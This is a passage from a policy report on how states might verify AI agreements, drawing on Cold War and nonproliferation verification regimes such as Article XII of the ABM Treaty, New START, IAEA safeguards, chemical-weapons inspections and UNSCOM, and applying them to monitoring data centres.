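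A site's user can change without any visible sign. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's 340 MW site. Outsiders learned of the change because the companies disclosed it. For a 221 MW site in Ulanqab, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, only as "possibly" owning and using the chips. Working back from a model to its site is no easier. *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40% of top models.

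Renting abroad hides even more, because the chips may be in one country, their owner in another and the user in a third. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* suggests that Chinese customers rent about 670,000 H100-equivalents from American cloud companies, including capacity in places such as Malaysia. It also cites a simulation by the newsletter ChinaTalk that gave about a million, enough to increase China's available compute by at least 80%, but stresses that nobody knows the true amount. If either figure is roughly right, the rented total is at least eight times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site, and images of every data centre in China would show none of it. The cloud companies' customer records would be much better evidence, and the American government can demand them more easily than the Chinese or British governments can.

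Better algorithms also make compute a less reliable guide to capability. Two developers with the same chips can produce models of very different quality, and distillation can give a developer some of the benefit of another company's compute. Estimates for language models from 2012 to 2023 suggest that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, work that needs a 100 MW site today would need only a 10 MW site in a little over two years, even without better chips.

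## Treaties that protect surveillance between rivals

No general rule requires a state to keep its data centres visible to foreign satellites. If an owner builds a roof over the cooling equipment, analysts abroad lose their best evidence and have no legal grounds to object. The United States and the Soviet Union were in the same position with missiles until the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring systems or hide what those systems were meant to observe. Later treaties repeated the promise, and some added exchanges of data, a shared network of sensors or agreed flights over each other's territory.

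### Article XII of the ABM Treaty

The treaty limited each country's defences against long-range missiles to two sites, later one, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The Soviet Union would not admit foreign inspectors, so each side had to check the other's compliance from outside its borders. Article XII, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces, covers these checks in three paragraphs.

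Paragraph 1 requires each party to use the "national technical means of verification at its disposal", which meant mainly reconnaissance satellites. Though worded as a duty, this in effect gave both sides a right to watch each other. Their methods had to be consistent with "generally recognized principles of international law", which the treaty does not list. Spy planes in foreign airspace clearly fail this condition, while satellites meet it only if photography from orbit is lawful. Moscow had stopped disputing that in 1963 but never officially explained why, according to *Technology and politics*, a chapter in a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). By agreeing to Article XII, Moscow came close to consenting to satellite photography, though not for every purpose. In 1979, a Soviet article on space law still argued that it was unlawful to use a satellite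 to collect intelligence beyond what the treaty's verification required.

Paragraph 2 forbids interference with the other side's technical means when used in accordance with paragraph 1. In a letter to President Nixon, the US State Department (1972) gave interfering with a satellite in orbit as an example of what this prohibits. Nobody on the ground can tell whether a passing satellite is checking compliance with a treaty or choosing targets, so the protection extended beyond satellites used for verification. Gleason and Riesbeck (2020), writing for the Aerospace Corporation, an American research body, conclude that in practice it came to cover all of both countries' military and intelligence satellites. Either side could raise cases of accidental interference in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body for questions about compliance.

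Paragraph 3 forbids deliberate concealment that impedes verification, but exempts existing practices in construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so. New practices with an innocent explanation were harder to judge. From 1973, American engineers put shelters of about 250 square metres over missile silos they were rebuilding, to keep out the weather. The Soviet Union complained under the matching clause of the Interim Agreement, a companion deal on offensive missiles. The United States denied hiding anything, but in 1977 it cut the shelters to about half the size. The clause gave the Soviet Union a way to complain and the United States a reason to respond, although it did not settle who was right.

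### Why nobody defined the term

None of these treaties defines "national technical means". According to FAS, CIA director Richard Helms said in 1971 that the vagueness protected intelligence methods and avoided offending the Soviets, who would not explicitly agree to anything that looked like an infringement of their territory. American officials also worried that if they listed the protected systems, any they left out would lose protection. Gleason and Riesbeck add that a state is less likely to cheat if it doesn't know exactly what the other side can see.

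The vagueness caused trouble where the two sides disagreed. American listening posts in third countries picked up signals from Soviet missile tests, but as SIPRI recounts, Moscow never accepted these posts as national technical means. It could therefore claim it was free to interfere with them.

Lawyers generally take "national technical means" to exclude spies, since a human agent is not a technical means and probably breaches the host's sovereignty by working on its territory. Network intrusion is harder to exclude because it is certainly technical, and the *Tallinn Manual* reports that most of its experts thought copying data remotely broke no rule of international law. If an AI treaty copied Article XII of the 1972 ABM Treaty, a state that had signed it could argue that its hackers were a national technical means and that the other side must not interfere with them. The negotiators had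 no reason to consider this in 1972, so anyone who reuses their wording for AI would need to exclude intrusion expressly. Otherwise, developers could reasonably fear that the treaty had permitted the theft of their model weights.

### Encrypted missile tests

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements to its engineers, and anyone with a suitable antenna can record them. This telemetry helps outsiders estimate the missile's accuracy and its throw-weight, which is the load it can carry. The SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, limited throw-weight but not accuracy, so each side was entitled to only some of the information in the other's telemetry.

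SIPRI reports that the Soviet Union began encrypting its telemetry in the mid-1970s, after learning through espionage how well American satellites could intercept it. In a common understanding attached to SALT II, the two sides agreed that each could encrypt telemetry unless this impeded verification, but they did not agree on what "impeded" meant. The Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, said his country would not encrypt anything essential to verification, yet the American press later reported that it had encrypted all the telemetry from some tests of a new missile. President Reagan formally accused Moscow of a violation in January 1984. The understanding had no legal force by then, because the United States had never ratified the treaty.

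When American representatives complained in the joint commission, the Soviets reportedly asked which data they needed and which they believed were encrypted. A precise answer would have revealed how the Americans collected telemetry and what they could not learn in other ways. The United States had not proposed a total ban on encryption, possibly because parts of its armed forces wanted to keep the option.

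SIPRI's chapter concluded that a complete ban was the best solution, though a difficult one for Moscow. START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, came close to a complete ban by requiring each side to broadcast the telemetry from its missile tests openly and hand over recordings, with limited exceptions. Its successor, New START, reduced this to exchanges on up to five tests per side each year. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the parties no longer needed such extensive data because the new treaty did not limit new types of missile. The amount of data shared thus depended on the limits it helped to check, which is a sensible precedent for AI developers who fear that any disclosure will lead to unlimited disclosure.

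### New START and what satellites missed

New START came into force on 5 February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. It kept the three promises of Article XII in almost the same words and combined them with declarations. For example, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the Votkinsk factory, so that American satellites could watch for it. Every missile and bomber also carried its own identifier.

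By early 2021, the United States and Russia had carried out 328 on-site inspections under New START and exchanged 21,727 notifications, about six a day for ten years, according to FAS's *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. The treaty allowed each side 18 inspections a year, but the pandemic stopped them in the spring of 2020 and they never resumed.

Russia suspended New START in February 2023 and stopped sending data and notifications, but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. Vladimir Putin's conditions for resuming had little to do with monitoring. He wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine and to bring France and Britain into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The United States then withheld its own data as a countermeasure.

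The suspension tested what satellites and other national means could establish without cooperation. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. The department could not certify that Russia had stayed below 1,550 warheads, because Russia was already close to that number and may have exceeded it slightly for part of the year. Satellite images can be used to count silos and submarines, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. None of the violations in the public part of the report involved interference with satellites, so Russia may have kept its promise not to interfere with them for longer than it kept most of its other promises under the treaty.

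The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year, but the United States did not take this up. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, quotes President Trump as saying in January that "if it expires, it expires". In November, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This agreement in principle does not protect satellites.

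Gleason and Riesbeck seem to have overstated slightly when they called New START the only binding treaty ban on interference left between Washington and Moscow. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 has a similar clause and appears to remain in force, but it covers only the means of checking the size of underground nuclear tests. The Outer Space Treaty also requires "due regard" for other states' interests, which many scholars think rules out deliberate interference with their satellites. For most purposes, American and Russian satellites again depend on each side's tolerance rather than on a treaty. China was never a party to the bilateral treaties, so the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, seem never to have had such a clause in force between them.

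### The test-ban network

Both countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions. Most of the states that negotiated it had few or no satellites, so they designed a shared International Monitoring System with 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries.

| Technology | Planned stations | What they detect |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Shock waves in the ground |
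| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at half the stations, gases |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sound waves in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |

The stations send their readings to Vienna, where a data centre analyses them and makes them available to every member state. About 90% of the network is running, although the treaty has never come into force. The United States and China have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, including the first in 2006, which probably had a yield below one kiloton.

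The negotiators found it harder to agree on whether a state could also use its own intelligence to accuse another. The United States wanted to do so, while China and several developing countries feared that this would license spying. As a compromise, Article IV does not bar any party from using information from national technical means, provided that it obtained the information consistently with international law, "including that of respect for the sovereignty of States". Parties may not interfere with such means, but they may protect sensitive sites unrelated to the treaty.

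A state can base a request for an on-site inspection on the network's readings, its own technical means or both. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must then approve the inspection, so a rival's intelligence is not enough on its own to trigger one. When China signed the treaty, it declared that it firmly opposed the abuse of verification rights, including the use of espionage or human intelligence to infringe its sovereignty.

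For AI, Article IV is probably a better starting text than Article XII, because the United States and China have both signed it and it at least begins to deal with intelligence that a state should not have collected. The network has no obvious counterpart in AI because, unlike an underground explosion, which shakes instruments on other continents, a training run produces no signal that a foreign station could record. An international body could still pool satellite images and electricity data, which would help countries that cannot collect their own.

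### Open Skies

President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Moscow dismissed the idea as "legalized espionage", in the words of a document in the CIA's online archive. President George H. W. Bush revived the proposal in 1989, and the Treaty on Open Skies came into force in 2002 with members across Europe and North America.

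Each member had to accept a quota of flights and could make no more than that number itself. The United States had to accept up to 42 a year, as did Russia and Belarus together. The observing state gave at least 72 hours' notice before its team arrived. Officials from the host state flew on the aircraft, and the host could insist on supplying it. A member could close an area only for flight safety, so it could not exclude a military base on grounds of secrecy.

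The treaty limited the sensors' resolution instead. Cameras could show details down to 30 centimetres, infrared scanners 50 centimetres and radar three metres. This was enough to tell a tank from a lorry, but not to study the tank's design. The host country could examine the equipment beforehand and received a copy of the images, and other members could buy copies. If one government accused another, both could examine the same images, which is seldom true of satellite intelligence.

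Members of the Open Skies Treaty flew more than 1,500 missions before its two largest parties left. The United States withdrew in November 2020, complaining that Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad to 500 kilometres and barred flights near its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. Russia left in December 2021 after failing to get guarantees that the remaining members would not pass images to the United States.

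Ordinary cameras on such flights would reveal little about data centres that commercial satellites do not, since the sharpest commercial images now have a resolution of about 30 centimetres. The infrared scanner would be more useful, because thermal images from civilian satellites are far coarser than 50 centimetres. A low flight could show which cooling units were running and roughly how hard. A modest agreement might allow a few such flights a year over sites that each side had declared.

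### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

Cold War negotiators mostly limited things they could count or estimate from outside. The SALT agreements counted missile launchers because satellites could see them but not the warheads. The ABM Treaty restricted most large radars whose average power in watts, multiplied by antenna area in square metres, exceeded three million. Both quantities were reasonably easy to estimate from a distance. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, where the treaty did not allow radars of that kind. Moscow claimed for years that it was for tracking objects in space, and did not admit the violation until 1989.

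Negotiators could use a data centre's power supply as a similar measure, counting every site as if its owner had filled it with the most efficient chips available. Huawei's Horinger site would then count as about 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of the 81,000 that Epoch AI estimates. China would object to the inflated figure but could correct it by letting someone inspect the chips. START I had a comparable rule that assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, regardless of how many it carried.

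The comparison does not extend to what the chips compute. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, point out that chips are traceable and quantifiable but that computations leave no physical trace. Dangerous AI work may also be easier to hide than missiles. SIPRI's chapter considered a scenario in which the Soviet Union hid 500 missiles in ordinary-looking buildings, and found it absurd because so many people would have to keep the secret for so long. It proposed the working rule that the more a violation matters militarily, the harder it is to hide. This rule still seems sound for a data centre of several hundred megawatts, but it is doubtful for a better training method or a copied model that fits on a few drives and runs on a small cluster.

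The Cold War treaties also depended on rough parity. By 1972 both sides had reconnaissance satellites, and the telemetry exchanges and Open Skies quotas later gave them equal rights. The United States and China can both watch each other well from orbit, but China would gain less from an agreement to stay visible, because Beijing can already learn from American permits and company filings much that Washington has to infer from satellite images. China would probably want something in return. It might also suspect that any count would lock in the American lead, since Colossus 2 alone has about 14 times the estimated computing power of Horinger.

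Most of these clauses helped to check a particular promise. Open Skies is a partial exception, since it limited no weapons and was meant to build confidence in general. A treaty can protect satellites without limiting weapons, but a ban on concealment must specify what parties have to leave uncovered. The United States and China do not appear to have agreed on any limit on AI that satellites could help to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that would rely partly on states' own intelligence gathering, but acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist.

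### A clause for data centres

A much smaller agreement could protect only satellite observation. Each party would promise not to interfere with satellites that observe data centres, and not to disguise any data centre above an agreed size, perhaps 50 megawatts. A ban on concealment has to specify what may not be concealed, and this threshold would do so without restricting what anyone may build.

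The main argument for such a clause is that governments would have to concede very little. Gleason and Riesbeck favour a separate agreement on satellites, outside any arms treaty, because it would only preserve a status quo that dates from the 1970s. They add that governments could use a non-binding memorandum if the US Senate would not ratify a treaty. The same reasoning applies to data centres, which satellites already photograph. Al Majalla's *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control* makes a related proposal that would protect commercial as well as government satellites in peacetime. This extension matters for AI because most public estimates of foreign computing power rely on commercial images, which a clause about "national" means might not cover.

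The clause would also make camouflage a violation in itself. If American analysts found an undeclared 100-megawatt site under a false factory roof, they could demand an explanation without proving what its chips had computed. At present, they would have no agreed place to raise their suspicion. Large data centres usually take a year or more to build, so satellite images would often reveal such a site before anyone used it.

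Images protected by such a clause would show buildings but not what the chips inside were computing, so they would not reveal an AI system's capabilities. Governments might also rely too heavily on the clause and postpone the harder work of testing models and checking how companies use their chips.

An exemption for existing building practices, like the one in Article XII, would weaken the clause further. Amazon's buildings without visible fans and China's roofed substations would probably count as existing practice, although they make estimates harder. Without the exemption, companies would have to redesign buildings to make foreign analysts' work easier. Some owners also have a legitimate reason to hide their equipment, since a picture of where the cooling and power lines run would help someone plan an attack. SIPRI made the same point about reconnaissance satellites, which were used to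 verify treaties but also gave the United States its most important data for choosing targets.

Telling a rival what not to cover would also reveal which features the analysts rely on, much as a precise complaint about telemetry would have done. This matters less for data centres, because Epoch AI has already published most of the method.

On balance, the clause protecting surveillance looks worth having if both sides treat it as a way to keep track of large sites. Governments would be roughly where the State Department was in 2024, fairly sure that they had not missed anything very large but unable to see inside what they had found. Under New START, the two sides learned how many warheads a missile carried by sending an inspector to look at it.

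## Inspectors inside sites that hold secrets

Under New START, Russia could cover each warhead on a missile before American inspectors counted them. The inspectors saw how many warheads there were but not their shape, which might have revealed something about the design. Most inspections of secret sites depend on a similar bargain, in which the two sides agree on a narrow question and the host may hide whatever the inspector does not need to see to answer it.

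### Nuclear accounts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the longest experience of inspecting sites that hold secrets. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the agency check all their nuclear material. The five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, admit inspectors only to facilities they choose to offer. The IAEA calls these checks safeguards. According to its brochure on them, more than 275 inspectors make over 3,000 visits and inspections a year.

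A state begins by declaring its nuclear material and the design of its plants. The inspectors then do something that the brochure compares to auditing a bank. They compare a plant's books with the state's reports, then count, weigh and measure the material to make sure it is there. For each accounting period they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

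Accounts of nuclear material seldom balance exactly, because every measurement has an error. At a plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 1% is 80 kilograms, and the IAEA assumes that eight kilograms could be enough for a bomb. Accounting alone therefore cannot rule out theft at a large plant, so the agency also uses seals, cameras and swipe samples of dust, which can show what material people have handled in a room.

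Accounting protects secrets fairly well because the quantities reveal little about the technology. A company can show that all its uranium is present without explaining how its centrifuges work. But the accounts cover only what the state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites.

The IAEA's member states responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their existing agreements. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), the State Department's analysis for the Senate, explains the changes. States that adopt the protocol must also declare uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges, exports of special equipment and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site for another inspection.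 They can also ask to take environmental samples at places the state has not declared.

The protocol forbids the agency to check these wider declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so it has to choose which ones to check. In 2014 it made 78 visits under additional protocols, compared with more than 2,700 ordinary inspections and design checks (IAEA, 2015). The visits are rare, but a state planning a secret programme has to keep many more declarations consistent with each other and with what other countries know.

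Wider access made it more likely that inspectors would see something they should not, so the protocol lets the host ask for managed access. Under the American version, the host may, for example, remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict sampling to the purpose of the visit. In exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of a site. Unlike ordinary NPT members, the United States can also exclude inspectors altogether if it decides that a visit would expose activities of direct national security significance.

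The United States accepted all of this voluntarily. It offered to accept ordinary safeguards in 1967 because countries such as Germany and Japan feared that inspection would burden their companies and expose their trade secrets while American companies avoided it. The State Department called the offer critical to winning those countries over. It also considered the later American decision to sign the Additional Protocol an important factor in other states' decisions to sign.

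### Intelligence and the North Korean waste

The North Korean case tested whether the IAEA could use intelligence from governments. In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples, and by July the results did not fit the declaration. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, told the Security Council in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993) that the plutonium and the waste were like two gloves that did not match. The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, but they could not show whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

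Blix's team looked for the missing waste, which is much harder to hide than plutonium because producing each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. An outside party gave the IAEA satellite pictures of two likely waste stores at the Yongbyon nuclear centre. One was a building that two IAEA officials had visited in September 1992, when their hosts told them it had a single storey. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping now hid. At the other site, someone had covered the ground with earth, erased the road and planted trees.

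The agency first asked for an informal visit. On 9 February 1993 it formally requested a special inspection, which can cover places that a state has not declared. North Korea replied that the sites were military. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that North Korea had also objected to the agency's use of information from a third party. The agency answered that its own samples had cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore the third party's pictures.

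Blix's staff showed the pictures in a closed session to the agency's Board of Governors, which consists of member states. The Board had previously held that the staff should not use information that only some states could supply, according to an interview in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from the American national laboratory PNNL. After 1993 the use of such information became routine. The IAEA says that this information is a very small part of what it uses, and that agency analysts validate it and compare it with other evidence.

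North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the Security Council. The agency had used a sound combination of its own measurements and other people's photographs to show that the declaration was probably false. But it never got into the two sites to take samples, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

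Iran is a current example of the same limit. In June 2026 France, Germany, Britain and the United States complained that the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material it could not verify, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In their statement, published by the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they blame Iran for keeping inspectors out of its most sensitive sites for a year. The United States had bombed those sites in June 2025, so Iran's refusal is only part of the explanation. Even an inspection system that can withstand a good deal of suspicion probably cannot survive a war over the sites it inspects.

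### A chemical inspection, step by step

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer model for AI than nuclear safeguards because its inspectors regularly enter private factories, including American and Chinese ones, on the same terms. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, and a 1998 statute governs their entry to private sites in the United States.

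A plant might make thiodiglycol, a solvent for inks and dyes that can be turned into mustard gas in one step. The company reports its output to its government, which declares the plant to the OPCW. When the OPCW selects the plant for inspection, it must notify the government at least 48 hours before the team reaches the site. When the team enters the country, officials may examine its equipment to check that it carries only approved instruments.

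Plant staff brief the inspectors for no more than three hours on the layout, the processes and the safety rules. The inspectors then walk through the areas where the company stores, makes and disposes of the chemical. They look for pipes, ventilation or safety equipment that an ink ingredient would not require. They compare the declared output with production logs, deliveries and stock, much as nuclear inspectors do. If they want a photograph, they ask the host to take it.

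Inspectors may also ask for a sample. A plant employee draws it while they watch, and the host can keep part of it to test itself. The team's instrument separates the sample into its components and identifies them by the masses of their fragments. The host can ask for "blinded" operation, in which the software compares the results with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and displays only the matches. The inspectors then learn whether the sample contains mustard gas, for example, but not what else the company puts in its product.

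The team must finish within 96 hours unless the host government agrees to more time. It discusses its preliminary findings with the host government within a day of finishing and completes a factual report within ten days. The host government can attach comments before the report goes to the OPCW's director general.

Several measures protect confidential business information. Inspectors may request only what they need for their task, and they sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave the OPCW. A state can classify what it hands over, and sensitive papers may stay in a locked container at the plant for the next visit. In its rules for confidential material, the OPCW (2008) specifies a room at its headquarters, with two staff members present to check the identity of a state's representative, and advises against sending such material by e-mail, courier or ordinary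 fax. There seems to be no well-known case of a company losing an important trade secret through one of these inspections, although a company that lost one might never find out.

### The inspection nobody has requested

The convention also allows a challenge inspection, which a member state can request at any place in another member's territory.

| | Routine inspection of the thiodiglycol plant | Challenge inspection |
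|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The OPCW | Any member state that suspects a breach |
| Where | A declared plant | Any site, declared or not |
| Notice | 48 hours before the team reaches the plant | 12 hours before the team enters the country |
| Latest entry to the site | On arrival | 108 hours after the team enters the country |
| Normal maximum stay | 96 hours | 84 hours |
| Who can stop it | Nobody | Three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council, within 12 hours |

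Managed access matters most here, because the site may be a military base or a weapons laboratory with no connection to chemistry. The convention's list of measures is nearly identical to the one the United States later agreed with the IAEA. The convention's list also includes random selective access, in which the inspectors choose some rooms to open and the host keeps the rest closed. If one room out of 20 contains evidence and the inspectors open five, they have a 25% chance of finding it. If four rooms contain evidence, the chance rises to about 72%. The method is therefore better at detecting violations that need a lot of space. A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

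No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. One reason is that a request amounts to a public accusation, and the accuser would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. That risk is greater because the host may have five days between the first notice and the team's entry to the site. The accuser might also have to reveal how it knew where to look, and the accused might demand an inspection in return.

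Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the OPCW oversaw the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. OPCW investigators later attributed several further chemical attacks to Syrian government forces. Other governments suspected for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they relied on special missions and investigations and never requested a challenge inspection. The power to request one may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure that, and almost 30 years without use have made it harder to use.

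### Why biological inspections failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, though its members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have created them. By the spring of 2001, the Hungarian chairman of the negotiations, Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 200 pages. Under it, states would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, accepted occasional visits to randomly chosen ones, and allowed investigations of suspected violations.

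On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said further changes could not rescue it. The United States argued that the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk without catching cheats. The talks worked by consensus and soon stopped. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the members have still not agreed on an inspection system.

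The technical objection to the protocol was serious. A nuclear inspector can measure plutonium in kilograms, but a biologist can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample and destroy it within hours. The same fermenter can make vaccines or weapons, and finding a dangerous microbe proves little because legitimate researchers keep them too. Supporters of the protocol mostly accepted this and did not claim that it would detect every violation. They argued that it would have made secret work riskier and more expensive.

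The objection about secrets looks weaker. Britain ran practice inspections at pharmaceutical sites in the 1990s, which suggested that managed access could protect commercial information. American drug companies were not persuaded, because a production strain or fermentation recipe can be very valuable and a skilled visitor might recognise it at a glance. The American government also had secret biodefence projects, which the *New York Times* revealed in September 2001. They included building a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The government considered the work legal, but inspectors would have asked awkward questions about it.

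Other governments also had reservations, and some wanted the protocol to weaken export controls on biological equipment, so the draft might have failed even with American support. Of the cases in this section, biology most resembles AI software, because the same equipment serves civilian and military purposes, a small copy is enough to restart a program, and the most valuable secrets belong to private companies.

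### The warhead behind the light

Some inspection measurements reveal secrets themselves. An inspector who wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead can measure the gamma rays coming out of it. But the full spectrum, which shows how many rays arrive at each energy, can also reveal what the warhead contains and something about how it is built. An information barrier takes the measurement inside a closed device, checks it against an agreed test and shows only whether it passed.

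Britain and Norway began building an information barrier in 2007 and used it in an exercise in Norway in June 2009. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the NPT forbids Britain to help Norway make such weapons, so Norwegian scientists could not go near a real warhead. The teams used a radioactive cobalt-60 source instead. They also swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear power, "Torland", and the British playing inspectors from "Luvania", which had no nuclear weapons.

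Cobalt-60 emits gamma rays at two characteristic energies, 1,173 and 1,332 kiloelectronvolts. The device recorded the spectrum and checked it for both peaks. The inspectors saw a green light if the object passed and a red one if it failed, but never the spectrum. They used tags and seals to follow the object through its mock dismantlement, so that nobody could swap it between measurements.

The seals could show that the object at the end of the exercise was the same one as at the beginning, but the inspectors had to take their hosts' word that it had been a weapon in the first place. The device's green light showed only that the container held cobalt-60. With a real warhead, a similar device might confirm the presence of plutonium of a certain quality, but that wouldn't prove the object was a bomb.

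Both sides also have reason to distrust the device. The host fears that it will store or leak the spectrum, while the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show green. Once the device has measured a real warhead, the host will not let it leave the site, so the inspector cannot take it home and open it.

A partial solution is to build several identical copies of the device and let the inspectors choose one at random to use, then take the others apart. If the host has rigged one copy out of ten, it has a 10% chance that the inspectors will use that one. If it has rigged more than one, the inspectors will find at least one rigged copy among those they take apart. With only two copies, rigging one has a 50% chance of success. These figures assume that the inspectors can recognise a rigged copy when they open it, which is difficult with modern electronics. The two countries went on to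 design versions for plutonium, but the problem of trusting the device remained unsolved.

### A trial between rivals

Britain and Norway are allies, but rivals have tried something similar. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had ratified it when the Reagan administration accused the Soviets of probably exceeding the limit. Soviet officials wanted to measure explosions with distant seismometers, while the Americans preferred a method called CORRTEX. Scientists lower an electrical cable into a hole near the explosive, and the shock wave crushes the cable as it advances. They then calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortens. CORRTEX measures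 the explosion more directly than seismometers do, but it requires foreign scientists to work beside a nuclear device for weeks.

The two governments agreed to try both methods in a Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans measured one at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Each host kept the design of its nuclear device secret. It could also examine the visitors' equipment and measure its own explosion for comparison.

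The experiment also let the Americans check their seismic estimates. An explosion in the hard rock under Semipalatinsk sends out a stronger signal than an equally large one in Nevada, and analysts who did not allow enough for this had overestimated the size of Soviet tests. The dispute about cheating therefore came partly from poor calibration, and distant measurements alone could not easily have settled it.

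In 1990 the two sides signed a new protocol that allowed both methods and provided for "anti-intrusiveness" devices to stop the visitors' instruments from recording anything about the weapon's design. The treaty came into force that December, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last test. The trial produced an agreement, but the agreement came after 14 years of argument, when relations were improving quickly for other reasons.

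American and Chinese nuclear laboratories began a more modest exchange in 1994. Their scientists shared techniques for verification and for protecting nuclear material, but avoided discussing weapon designs. The exchange ended in 1999 because a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead secrets, although the exchange does not seem to have been the source of the alleged theft.

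### The inspectors in Iraq

Governments that distrust inspectors usually cite the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM). The Security Council created it in April 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq had just lost a war and had little choice about admitting the inspectors, but it obstructed them from the beginning.

UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, and in 1995 it forced Iraq to admit to a biological weapons programme, partly by tracing large imports of nutrients used to grow bacteria. But it had few resources of its own. Governments lent it most of its experts and paid their salaries, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane. From about 1996, inspectors carried radio scanners to listen to Iraqi guards, because they suspected the guards were moving evidence just ahead of them.

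Those guards also protected Saddam Hussein, so the same recordings could help a foreign government overthrow him. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's eavesdropping for its own purposes. In March the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence, without UNSCOM's knowledge, had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras and had used them to intercept Iraqi military communications.

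UNSCOM's staff had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed the country for four days. Some of the targets belonged to the security organisations the inspectors had been studying. Iraq did not let inspectors return for almost four years. It might have expelled them anyway, since it had been accusing them of espionage for years while hiding evidence from them. But the revelations showed that the accusation was partly true, and ended what support UNSCOM still had from Russia, France and China.

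The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with a new commission, UNMOVIC, under Hans Blix. Its inspectors were UN employees, paid with money from Iraqi oil sales that the UN controlled. Blix accepted intelligence from governments about where to look, but in return he would not tell them what his inspectors had seen beyond what he reported to the Security Council.

UNMOVIC entered Iraq in November 2002, carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. American investigators found none after the invasion either, which confirmed UNMOVIC's doubts about some of the intelligence it had received. The new rules therefore seem to have produced honest inspections, but this did not prevent the war. A host could conclude that inspectors' good behaviour protects its secrets but does little for its security.

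### American auditors of Chinese auditors

Commercial regulators have had some success with China. A 2002 American law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States, wherever the firms are. China refused these inspections for years, saying that audit papers could contain state secrets and that foreign officials had no authority on its territory.

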